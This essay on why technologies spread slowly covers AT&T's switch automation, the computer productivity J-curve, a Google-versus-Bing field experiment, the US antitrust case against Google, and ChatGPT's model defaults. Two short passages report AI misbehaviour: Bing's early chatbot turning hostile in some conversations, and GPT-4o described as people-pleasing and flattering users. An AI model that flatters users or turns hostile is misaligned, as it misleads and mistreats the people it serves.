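AT&T dominated American telephone service from the 1880s to the 1980s. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. With that many operators, the company is unlikely to have overlooked the option of replacing them. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how long it took to do so.

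Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T's trials of automatic equipment in the early 1900s failed because the machines were no cheaper or better than operators. The company tested them almost continuously from 1907. In 1917 it advised its regional companies to install them in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last operators to be replaced worked on Santa Catalina Island, off California, where dialling began on 4 June 1978.

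AT&T had capital, capable managers and long experience with automatic switching, and it made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore set aside most of the usual explanations for slow adoption and offer two others, one for each part of the delay.

Until about 1919, operators were hard to replace because they did far more than connect calls. They timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers, helped confused callers and sorted out faults. Before a machine could replace them, AT&T needed new ways to do all of this, as well as new telephones, rewired exchanges, new directories and customers who knew how to dial. Some of what it needed had to be invented. For example, callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with ten numbers couldn't handle, so the company had to come up with the idea of printing letters beside the numbers.

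After 1919, city size explains most of the remaining delay. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about half a million and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators became slower and more expensive as a city grew, and machines reduced that problem. Small towns barely had the problem, so AT&T waited for better equipment or for the towns to grow.

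This explanation fits less well with the fact that small independent telephone companies were the first to buy Strowger's switches, especially for rural exchanges that they struggled to staff day and night. So the switches were worth having in some small places well before AT&T put them in big ones. The independents had different needs, and they presumably had less of an operator-based system to replace. AT&T also had to win over regional managers who doubted the savings and the reliability. Their doubts may have been prudent after the failed trials, but inertia would have looked the same from head office.

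### Computers and the J-curve

Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for the pattern in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. For example, a firm where 100 people make 100 units a year might buy computers and put ten people to work for a year on redesigning how the firm uses them. Output falls to 90 units with the same staff, so measured productivity drops 10%, because the statistics include the ten salaries but mostly leave out the value of the new procedures. If the redesign makes everyone 20% more productive, output then rises to 120.

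In a July 2026 note, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated such a curve for personal computers by comparing American industries over time. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that computers modestly reduced productivity for the first four years after 1981, when PCs went on sale. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked in year twelve at about 0.6 percentage points.

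Goldman estimates that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, including software, data systems and reorganisation, and that spending on reorganisation took off only in the mid-1990s. Gains were largest in the industries that invested most in redesigning work, not in those that bought computers earliest. This is good evidence that the other investments mattered, and it means that early buyers gained less from their haste than one might expect.

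But Peng gives two other reasons for the lag. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, and many uses, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people had joined. The twelve-year lag therefore reflects price, network effects and complements together, so no one can tell from it how long reorganisation alone takes. The curve also measures when computers raised productivity, which is later than when people started using them. If AI followed the same timeline from ChatGPT's release in 2022, clear gains would come around 2030 and peak around 2034, but that assumes the same mix of causes. According to the note, companies are buying AI hardware faster than they bought computers at the same stage, but reorganising more slowly.

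### Telling waiting from inertia

When people adopt a technology faster where it is more profitable, as farmers did with hybrid corn, that is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because even people who rarely pay attention are more likely to notice a large gain than a small one. The link shows that farmers did not ignore profit altogether, but farmers who paid only partial attention would have produced much the same pattern of adoption.

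Comparing newcomers with existing users worked well for health plans, but it can also make sensible waiting look like inertia. New factories adopted electricity before old ones did, and the owners of the old factories were often right to wait. The comparison reveals inertia only when existing users could switch without giving up anything worth keeping. The employees Handel studied met that condition because they could have changed plans without losing their doctors.

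A better test is to change something that wouldn't matter to people who are waiting for good reasons. Far more new employees joined the pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied once enrolment became automatic, though the plan was no more generous. Waiting for a better pension can't explain that increase. In the 1940s, by contrast, the way farmers were offered tractors stayed the same, but wages doubled and tractors spread faster, as we would expect if farmers had been waiting for good reasons.

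A trial can also help show whether someone had good reasons to wait. Someone who did should go back to the old way afterwards, as 95% of London commuters did after the strike, while someone who had misjudged the new thing should keep using it. But trials work badly when the benefits depend on complementary changes. A factory owner who borrowed an electric motor for a month and connected it to the old shafts would have returned it without learning how useful it would be in a redesigned factory.

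Historians usually can't run such tests, so they use prices and costs to work out whether a change would have been profitable. These calculations can err in either direction. Farmers of the 1920s seem slow to buy tractors if we consider only the price, because later buyers also had better machines to choose from and had to pay workers higher wages. A model with enough adjustable settings can make a real mistake look sensible, because the settings can be chosen to fit what people did.

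Workers may also have good reasons for avoiding AI that don't serve their employers. Lichtenberg cites an April 2026 survey in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. Some may have found the tools useless for the job, and others may fear that the tools will replace them. A worker who avoids helping to automate his own job isn't making a mistake, but his employer loses the same output as if he were. Calling this waiting or inertia would miss the conflict of interest between them.

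### What a better AI model would change

If price or quality is the obstacle, better AI should speed up adoption, as better tractors did, but only if the improvement is in what the user lacks. A model that solves harder mathematics doesn't help an office that needs every invoice processed correctly, just as a stronger tractor didn't help a farmer whose crop it couldn't work. For some users, as for the farmers of western Kansas, the product will never pay for itself.

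If complements are the obstacle, how much better AI speeds adoption depends on the kind of use. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between AI that fits into an existing process, such as software that flags fraudulent payments, and AI that needs a new system around it, such as a shop that sends customers goods before they order them. A company can start using a better fraud detector almost at once. The shop would need new warehouses and a way to handle returns, which more accurate predictions of what customers want would not provide.

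AI may be able to supply some complements itself, which hybrid corn and electric motors could not. A system that can rewrite a company's software, convert its records and teach its staff shortens the wait. It can't give a regulator's approval or a union's consent, and somebody still has to rewire the exchange. A large enough improvement can also make it worth abandoning an old system early. In the factory example, the owner who turned down a new plant at $85 should scrap the old one at once if the new plant's cost falls to $75.

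However, fast progress can delay the complements. Someone who pays for a chatbot by the month loses little when a better one appears. A firm that spends a year building its procedures around a particular model is more like the buyer of the $1,000 tractor, because the next model may make part of that work worthless. Such a firm might reasonably put off the reorganisation even if it already uses a chatbot every day.

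If people aren't considering the product, a better model does little by itself to increase use. The adoption curve would show the same slow start as the one for tractors, and a historian could easily mistake this for users waiting for the model to improve.

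## Google, Bing and what a field experiment found

Web search is a good place to test the two explanations against each other. Changing search engine is free, takes a minute or two and needs no new skill or equipment, so almost nobody has to wait for a complement before switching. People who stay with Google either prefer it or stay out of inertia.

Google has about 90% of the world's web search market. The company says it won those users by being better, and its co-founder Larry Page said in 2012 that competition was "only a click away". American antitrust officials say Google protected its position by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. In spring 2024, Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to test how far each side was right.

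### Putting Google users on Bing

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. Everyone used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

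The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A small control group only learned how to change bookmarks. The researchers asked the active-choice group which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through the settings. This removed inattention and most of the effort of switching, but gave people no information about Bing.

The other two groups tried Bing. The researchers offered people in the paid-switch group $1, $10 or $25 to use it for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default, with the same guidance as the active-choice group. They offered people in the default-change group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone, so anyone who did nothing stayed on Bing.

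Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group, who had to choose a search engine, switched to Bing. So most people who use Google prefer it, given what they believe about Bing. Of the few Bing users in the study, most of whom used Microsoft's Edge browser, 14% switched to Google when they had to choose.

Trying Bing made a large difference. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched for the two weeks, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing when they chose again without payment. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the paid-switch group, including people who had turned down the money, against 2.5% in the active-choice group.

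In the default-change group, 81% took the $10. Among those who changed their default, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people still on Bing who were asked why, about 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or thought it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

Of the people who kept using Bing after the longer trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The first reason means they had misjudged Bing, but the second may mean only that they had swapped one habit for another. When Allcott and colleagues redid their analysis assuming that everyone was forming a habit, their estimates of market shares barely changed. But if most people stayed out of habit, the experiment is weaker evidence that Google users had been making a mistake.

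Bing's rewards may also have kept some people using it after the study's payments stopped. Bing gives its users points worth up to $10 a month, and Google has no such scheme. Two-thirds of the Bing users in the study gave these rewards as a reason for using it. People who take surveys for pay are probably more easily swayed by such rewards than most people.

### How the researchers separated the causes

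Allcott and colleagues fitted the model of switching introduced earlier to these results, with each comparison between groups measuring a different cause.

The comparison of the active-choice and control groups measures switching costs. If the effort of changing the settings kept many people on Google, then guiding them through the change should have led many to switch, but almost nobody did. The researchers estimate the cost at 0.4 cents per fortnight, which they call negligible.

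That figure spreads a one-off cost over all the future fortnights in which the user would benefit. For someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, it's equivalent to paying about $2 once, or about $18 at the top of the estimate's margin of error. A one-off cost of $2 hardly matters to someone who expects to use the same search engine for decades. But if a product's lead will last only six months, $2 comes to about 16 cents a fortnight, which is enough to stop someone who only slightly prefers it from switching.

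The estimated share of people who never pay attention comes mainly from comparing the two groups that tried Bing, and a rough calculation gets close to the model's answer. In the default-change group, Bing had 73% of searches during the two paid days and settled at 40% after about four weeks. In the paid-switch group, where everyone had to choose again, it had 22% at that point. If shares of searches are treated as shares of people, 73 of every 100 people in the default-change group moved to Bing, and 22 would have stayed if asked to choose again, so 51 would have gone back to Google. Only 33 did, and the other 18, about 35% of the 51, stayed on a search engine they didn't prefer.

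The full model gives 34%, with a margin of error from 20% to 41%. It gives everyone else an 82% chance of reconsidering their search engine in any fortnight. Both calculations assume that people learned about as much from two days of Bing as from two weeks. The researchers reached similar conclusions with other assumptions about the speed of learning.

Mistaken beliefs are the third cause. By the model's estimate, the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterwards. That 21-cent drop matters because many people prefer Google only slightly. A $1 offer gave Bing 31% of searches during the two paid weeks. Others dislike the idea of using Bing much more, and even $25 raised its share only to 74%.

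The researchers also deliberately made Bing worse for half of those who accepted $10, by having the extension secretly reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page so that the best links came last. Clicks on the top link fell by 15 percentage points, and these users rated Bing lower than those who saw the normal version. Yet they rated the relevance of its links only slightly below what Google users had expected of the normal version before trying it.

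When people chose a search engine again, those who had seen reversed results used Bing only 3.4 points less than the others. That difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Either way, the effect is small for a change as drastic as reversing the results. It suggests that a moderate change in the quality of search results leads few users to switch to or from a search engine, even after they have seen the change for themselves.

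### What share Bing would have without inertia

Allcott and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how Americans' desktop searches would divide between Google and Bing under different conditions. The last column of the table shows their estimate of each change's value to the average user, in dollars a year.

| Change | Bing's share | Value per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | – |
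| Everyone chooses actively, with the same beliefs as now | 10.9% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both are, but inertia remains | 20.3% | +$0.32 |
| Everyone chooses actively and knows how good both are | 24.2% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users see a choice screen | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users see a choice screen | 25.9% | +$0.06 |
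| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 11.1% | +$0.01 |

People who think slow adopters have good reasons can point to the fourth row, where Google would still have about 76% of searches without inertia or mistaken beliefs. Removing all the mistakes would also be worth only about $6 a year to the average user.

The same row also supports the other side, since Bing has less than half the share it would have if everyone were informed and attentive. Correcting beliefs alone would close about 70% of that gap, while making everyone choose actively would close none. Most inattentive Chrome users would choose Google anyway, so making them attentive changes little until they also know what Bing is like.

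Nearly all the value of active choice in the second row goes to people on Edge, whose default is Bing. They would gain about $42 a year each, against 8 cents for a Chrome user, because many of them would rather have Google and have never changed the setting. Their inertia benefits Bing, the less popular search engine. The $73 loss from making Bing the default everywhere has the same cause, since it would leave a larger number of inattentive people using Bing when they strongly prefer Google.

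Some of these numbers depend on modelling choices. In Allcott and colleagues' earlier version, from January 2025, Bing's share without inertia or mistaken beliefs was 26%. The calculations also assume that Google doesn't respond to losing users and that people don't recommend Bing to their friends.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment covered only desktop computers. According to evidence from the American antitrust trial, Bing handled 6% of all US searches around 2020 but only 1.3% of those on mobile devices. Changing a default is more awkward on a phone, so switching costs may be larger there. The participants were also younger and better educated than American adults generally, and the experiment excluded employer-managed computers, where users may be unable to change the default.

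*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that should fill part of this gap. The researchers use the iPhone's Shortcuts feature to change people's default search engine or show them a list of engines to pick from, sometimes with Google last and sometimes without it. They ask people to rate the engines before and after. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the paper.

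Several of the experimenters have ties to the two companies. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied data. But the researchers registered their plans before they began, and the results don't make either company look good.

### GPT-4 arrives in Bing

Bing became more capable a year before the experiment, when Microsoft relaunched it on 7 February 2023 with a chat feature built on a new OpenAI model. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released to its own customers. The relaunch made news around the world, and for some weeks Bing was the easiest place for an ordinary person to use the most capable language model available.

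Bing's market share hardly moved. StatCounter, which estimates search engines' shares from the visits they send to a large sample of websites, put Bing at about 3% worldwide in January 2023, 3.4% at the end of that year and about 4% in early 2025. Google stayed at around 90%.

A rise from 3% to 4% is still a third more searches. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, and that about a third of the people using its new chat feature each day were new to Bing. StatCounter may also undercount Bing's use, because it misses people who read a chat answer without clicking a link. But even a large undercount would leave Bing far behind Google.

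Several things may explain why so few people moved. Microsoft at first put people on a waiting list and required them to use Edge, so they had to change browser as well as search engine. The chatbot turned hostile or strange in some early conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. Many searches also gain nothing from a chatbot. Someone who types a bank's name to reach its login page wants a link, which Google already supplies. People who did want a chatbot could use ChatGPT and keep Google for everything else.

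These are good reasons to stay with Google, so Bing's flat share doesn't show that inertia kept people from switching to a better product. Market shares can't measure people's opinions of quality directly, so the researchers asked people to rate Google's and Bing's AI chat on a scale from −2 (Google was a lot better) to 2 (Bing was a lot better).

In spring 2024, more than a year after the relaunch, the Google users who later accepted $10 to try Bing gave an average rating of −0.34, meaning they thought Google's AI chat was slightly better. Google had not yet put AI answers on its results page for most Americans, so some were perhaps thinking of Gemini, its separate chatbot. After two weeks with Bing, their average rating had risen by 0.64, which put Bing slightly ahead.

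A year of news coverage had mostly failed to change what people who weren't using Bing believed about its AI chat, but two weeks of use corrected those beliefs. The switching rule would lead us to expect this of an experience good. The same people changed their minds about Bing's results pages and adverts by about as much, so AI chat may not have been what persuaded anybody to stay. Nobody ran the experiment before February 2023, so we can't tell how many more people stayed with Bing because of GPT-4.

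The relaunch seems to have won over few searchers because most already thought Bing was worse than Google, few ever tried the new version, and Microsoft had improved something most of them weren't looking for in a search engine. Some people take it as proof that even GPT-4 couldn't break the Google habit, but these reasons explain the result better.

### The same capability on Google's page

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary links for people searching in the United States, and it later extended them to most of the world. Users did not have to sign up, install a browser or change a setting to see them. Google reported more than a billion monthly users of AI Overviews by October 2024, 1.5 billion by spring 2025 and over 2 billion by July 2025.

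The gap between 2 billion people and one percentage point of market share is mostly because Bing's users had to leave the product they knew, while Google's users only had to keep searching. Google's AI Mode, a chat-like version of search that people choose to open, had just over 100 million monthly users in the United States and India in July 2025, about a twentieth of the figure for AI Overviews. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the default, because AI Mode was only a few months old and available in few countries.

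Google's figure of 2 billion counts people who saw a summary, whether or not they read it, trusted it or would have asked for it. Users can't simply switch the summaries off. As with the pension default, the fact that people stayed is weak evidence that they like the summaries. The experiment suggests they would also have put up with some loss of quality.

How fast a capability spreads depends heavily on whether the company that already has the users adopts it. A challenger with a better model may need years to win over users one at a time, while an incumbent can reach most of them within months of deciding to. The incumbent's decision may depend on things that have little to do with the capability, such as the cost of each answer or the risk to its advertising business.

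### Choice screens

Regulators have tried to weaken the effect of defaults. After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, the company introduced a screen on new Android phones in Europe where users choose a search engine. Allcott and colleagues wrote in ProMarket, a competition-policy magazine from the University of Chicago, that the screen reduced Google's market share by less than 2 percentage points.

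That is close to the 1.3 points in their own calculation, which is reassuring because the two numbers come from different continents, devices and methods. The experiment's explanation fits both results. A choice screen makes people pay attention, but only when they know least about the alternatives, and most pick the name they recognise.

The researchers suggest making the less popular engine the default first and showing the choice screen two weeks later. They estimate that Bing would gain about 15 points and that users would on average be no worse off. This is hard to imagine as policy, because a regulator would be deliberately giving hundreds of millions of people a product that most of them like less, and even the researchers call it challenging to implement. The idea is more useful for showing that the order matters, since the same screen has more than ten times the effect when it comes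 after a trial.

Design could also matter more than this suggests. Kandula and colleagues cite research by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that found the order and presentation of a browser choice screen affected what people picked. But the participants were choosing in a simulation, not picking a browser they would have to keep using.

*The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2023) raises a different objection, that a dominant company's defaults deprive its rivals of the use they need to improve. In Hovenkamp's model, search engines get better as more people use them, so these defaults can do a lot of harm even when switching is easy. But a default for a small rival has the opposite effect, encouraging it to invest, so he doubts that choice screens should abolish defaults altogether.

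Hovenkamp and the experimenters disagree about how much a search engine learns from additional users. Allcott and colleagues studied about 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing and tracked how the results for those terms improved as more people searched for them. They estimate that if Bing had all of Google's data, people would click its top result 24.8% of the time, compared with 23.5% now. If that's right, the loop in Hovenkamp's model is weak. Allcott and colleagues call this analysis more speculative than their other findings because it requires strong assumptions.

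### The American case against Google

The US government sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text adverts beside search results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), he found that Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the exclusive default search engine. About half of American searches went through places that these contracts covered, and another 20% went through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves.

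The judge found that users rarely change the default, and that many don't know there is one. He also accepted the argument that a search engine with more users collects more data, improves, attracts still more users and earns more money to pay to be the default again.

Google responds that its users and partners chose it. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) writes for the company that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". She adds that Apple and Mozilla testified that they feature Google because it gives their users the best results.

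The experiment supports Google's claim that its users prefer it, since 98.8% of those who had to choose a search engine chose Google. It also supports the government's claim that the default contracts matter, though for a reason that gets less attention in the dispute. At least on desktop browsers, the default seems to keep people on Google more by preventing them from finding out whether they would prefer another search engine than by making it hard to leave for those who want to. Google could be right about what people prefer and still be paying partly to keep them from learning about Bing.

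In September 2025 the judge ruled on remedies and rejected the government's two most drastic requests, which were to make Google sell Chrome and to ban it from paying to be the default. Google could keep paying if the contracts weren't exclusive and let its partners change the default every year. The judge thought a ban on payments might stimulate competition, but he feared it would harm companies that depend on the money. He also declined to order a choice screen.

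Instead, the final judgment of December 2025 relies heavily on helping rivals to improve. For six years, the court will supervise an effort to open up the market, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index and some data on how people search. It must also supply them with search results and text adverts for five years, though a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches in the first year and a smaller share after that.

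By the estimates in the table, sharing search and click data would leave Google's market share unchanged. Bing would get only slightly better, most Google users wouldn't notice, and those who did wouldn't care much. Microsoft had the same problem with GPT-4. But the remedy goes further than what Allcott and colleagues modelled. It also includes ready-made search results, which could help a new company that has no index, and such a company might offer something other than a weaker version of Google.

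### What the remedy means for AI assistants

Chatbots barely figured in the case when it began. By 2025 the judge regarded them as a potential threat to Google's dominance, and he wrote the remedy to protect their ability to compete. The limits on exclusive contracts apply to Google's generative AI products as well as its search engine, so Google can't repeat with its Gemini assistant what it did with search. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also get the shared data and search results.

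The judge was more willing to let Google keep paying for defaults because AI companies now had more money to compete for those defaults than existing search engines did. In its cross-appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice argues instead that Google can use its monopoly profits to squash these new competitors, and that the opportunity for competition may close before the judge revisits the question. American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) claims that this is already happening. The group campaigns against corporate concentration, and Gemini's growth doesn't prove the claim, since it could also come from Google having a good model.

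The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but more than three months later Google still hadn't had to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The committee advising on the remedies hadn't yet worked out the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies count as competitors. Google was still disputing the details in the autumn, when it told the judge that the government's proposals went beyond the court's order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported.

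Google has appealed the ruling itself, and the government has appealed the decision to allow payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides had jointly asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026. Allcott and Gentzkow have filed a brief in the appeal, and Salz has joined a separate one with other economists.

If assistants are experience goods like search engines, the default matters most to people who have tried only one. Many people had already tried ChatGPT before any phone came with an AI assistant worth using, which gives OpenAI an advantage that Bing never had. For everyone else, the assistant that comes with their phone will probably be the first they try. The judgment lets Apple or Samsung install a rival to Gemini without losing Google's payments, but it doesn't require them to, and Google can still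 outbid the rival.

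## What AI users did when the models improved

People who already use ChatGPT don't have to change products to get a better model, because OpenAI can put one in the app overnight. Whether they benefit depends mostly on which model OpenAI makes the default and whether they like the result. Businesses can also use the same models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. Their developers have to pick a model themselves, so they face different obstacles.

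### ChatGPT starts choosing the model

When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, software called a router began choosing between fast and reasoning models for users. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day then rose from under 1% to 7%. Altman reported a rise from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who were already paying for better models. Willison said the figures showed how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o, the previous default, to a better model.

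OpenAI raised its message limits that week as well as changing the router. At launch, Plus subscribers could send 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade*. After complaints, Altman promised on 8 August to double the GPT-5 limits, in a post copied by Willison (2025). On 10 August, the day he published the usage figures, he announced a significant increase in the limits for reasoning, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* reported. The limit reached 3,000 messages a week on 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

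Higher limits probably explain little of the jump, since Altman counted users, not messages. The 3,000-message limit also came after his figures, and even a limit of 200 messages a week allows more than 28 a day.

Two other changes are harder to rule out as causes. The launch of a famous new model attracts curious people, and three days of data aren't enough to tell whether they kept using it. OpenAI also replaced a menu of names such as o3 and o4-mini with one that offered "GPT-5 Thinking", so some of the 24% probably chose reasoning themselves because they now understood the option. But OpenAI gave the new menu only to paying users, so the router is the most likely cause of the increase among free users.

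Even with the router, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a given day. OpenAI pays for every answer and decided how readily the router used the expensive model, so we can't tell from these shares how many people would have benefited from reasoning. But if the router was roughly right, most people's everyday questions didn't need it, and most of those who ignored the old menu on a given day lost little by doing so.

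### Why OpenAI withdrew the router

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. They now got the fast model unless they selected Thinking from a menu, much as before August. OpenAI said its aim was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, gives other reasons. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs more to run, and OpenAI was losing a lot of money.

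One anonymous source is weak evidence, but how OpenAI changed the default thinking time for paying users supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 it gave Plus subscribers a shorter default and kept the old one as an option. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the default again, saying that users preferred faster responses, and on 3 February it made another small cut.

People who prefer a quick answer may be right to. Suppose a fast model answers correctly 80% of the time and a reasoning model 90%, and a correct answer is worth $1 to the person asking. The extra thinking is worth 10 cents on average. If it takes two minutes and the person values their time at $15 an hour, waiting costs 50 cents. For a tax question where a correct answer is worth $50, the gain is $5 and the wait is worthwhile. Waiting often costs less than this because people can do something else in the meantime. Still,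 a router receives only the question, so it has to estimate how much the answer matters.

The January change also mistakenly reduced the thinking time of people who had chosen the longer setting, and OpenAI did not correct this until 4 February. So even someone who picks the more capable option can get less thinking time than they asked for.

By the end of October 2026, nearly all ChatGPT users were again choosing for themselves how much the model should think. Plus and Pro subscribers used a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and on the website only Business customers had a setting that added thinking automatically. Free users pressed a Think button. When OpenAI withdrew the router, it didn't say how far reasoning use fell among free users, which would have been the best test of the default's effect.

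Free users still get other improvements without asking. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna their default. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's answers contained a factual error about 62% less often than those of the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. About a billion people used ChatGPT every week by then. An improvement that doesn't slow answers down can therefore reach most users within weeks, but people use a slower one only when they think it is worth the wait.

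### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o both as the default and in the model menu, and many users complained immediately. Some objected to a faulty router, which had stopped working for part of launch day. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of a sales-software company, told Fortune (2025) that good routing "feels like magic" and bad routing "feels broken". Other users missed GPT-4o itself. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

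OpenAI gave way quickly. Altman promised on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and four days later the company restored it to the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat reported him saying that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer by adding small phrases such as "Good question". It also postponed retiring an older voice mode after hearing that some people were fond of that mode.

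On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Only paying users could choose the model, so if one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.1% of its daily users was probably several hundred thousand people. They also had to select the older model themselves, while ChatGPT defaulted to newer models that OpenAI had designed to feel more like the old one.

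Loss aversion would explain some of the anger, since GPT-4o's fans lost a manner they valued and gained accuracy they may have valued less. But many of them had used both models, unlike the Google users who had never tried Bing, so their choice looks more like an informed preference than inertia.

It is less clear whether GPT-4o was good for the users who preferred it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing, and reports that some users had grown attached to it. A model that flatters people can win a comparison without serving them better. OpenAI and some of its keenest customers had different ideas of what made a model better, and an argument about adoption that treats quality as a single number will miss this.

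OpenAI now changes models more gently. When GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, paying users could keep GPT-5 for three months, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a change in May 2026. In the October 2026 update, people who had left their menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it.

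### How deeply people use the models

*Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, January 2026) tries to quantify the overhang by measuring how much reasoning the models did for each user. It counts tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Among subscribers to the same plan, Plus, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. If both ratios describe the same people, heavy users also sent a little over twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median Plus subscriber.

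Even among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that large organisations buy for their staff, 14% had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search. These shares are more informative than the daily figures, because somebody might sensibly skip a feature on a given day, but a person who has never tried it can't know whether it would help.

The sevenfold gap is weaker evidence of wasted potential because it compares some users with others, whereas the overhang is the difference between how people use the tools and what the tools can do. OpenAI accepts that its measure is an imperfect proxy for this reason. Most activities have a few very heavy participants. The keenest 5% of library members probably borrow many times more books than the median member, but that doesn't mean the median member reads too little.

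Reasoning tokens also measure how much computation the model does, not the value of its answer. A model can use many tokens on a trivial question, or on a hard one that it then gets wrong. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. That is what we'd expect if the features were useful, but enthusiasts probably both use more features and give more generous estimates of the time they save.

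OpenAI controls part of what it was measuring. It published the report on 21 January 2026, eleven days after cutting the default thinking time because users preferred speed, and six weeks after withdrawing the router from free users. So it was presenting low use of reasoning as a problem while reducing it in its own product. Both decisions could be right if a few important questions need far more reasoning and most need none, but then the typical user's low total doesn't show that anything is wrong.

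OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the findings. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) used them to present new partnerships in education, health and other services. Its author, George Osborne, is a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments. He wrote that countries that don't close the gap risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse. One of his main findings was that some countries use three times as much reasoning per person as others. But that figure also covers only Plus subscribers, and the top three countries were Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. A $20 subscription is a large expense there, so the people who buy one are probably unusually keen, as OpenAI acknowledges in its note on methods.

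### Companies with the same models

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, ranks business customers each month by how many tokens the models write per active user. In January the top 10% of firms had 2.6 times as many as typical firms (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles). By June the ratio was 8.3.

Use per person at the typical firms grew between 1.9-fold and 2.8-fold over the year, depending on the industry, but the gap widened because use at the top firms grew much faster. OpenAI redoes the ranking every month, so the leaders in June may not be the same firms as the leaders in January, and the figures can't show whether a fixed group of firms increased its lead.

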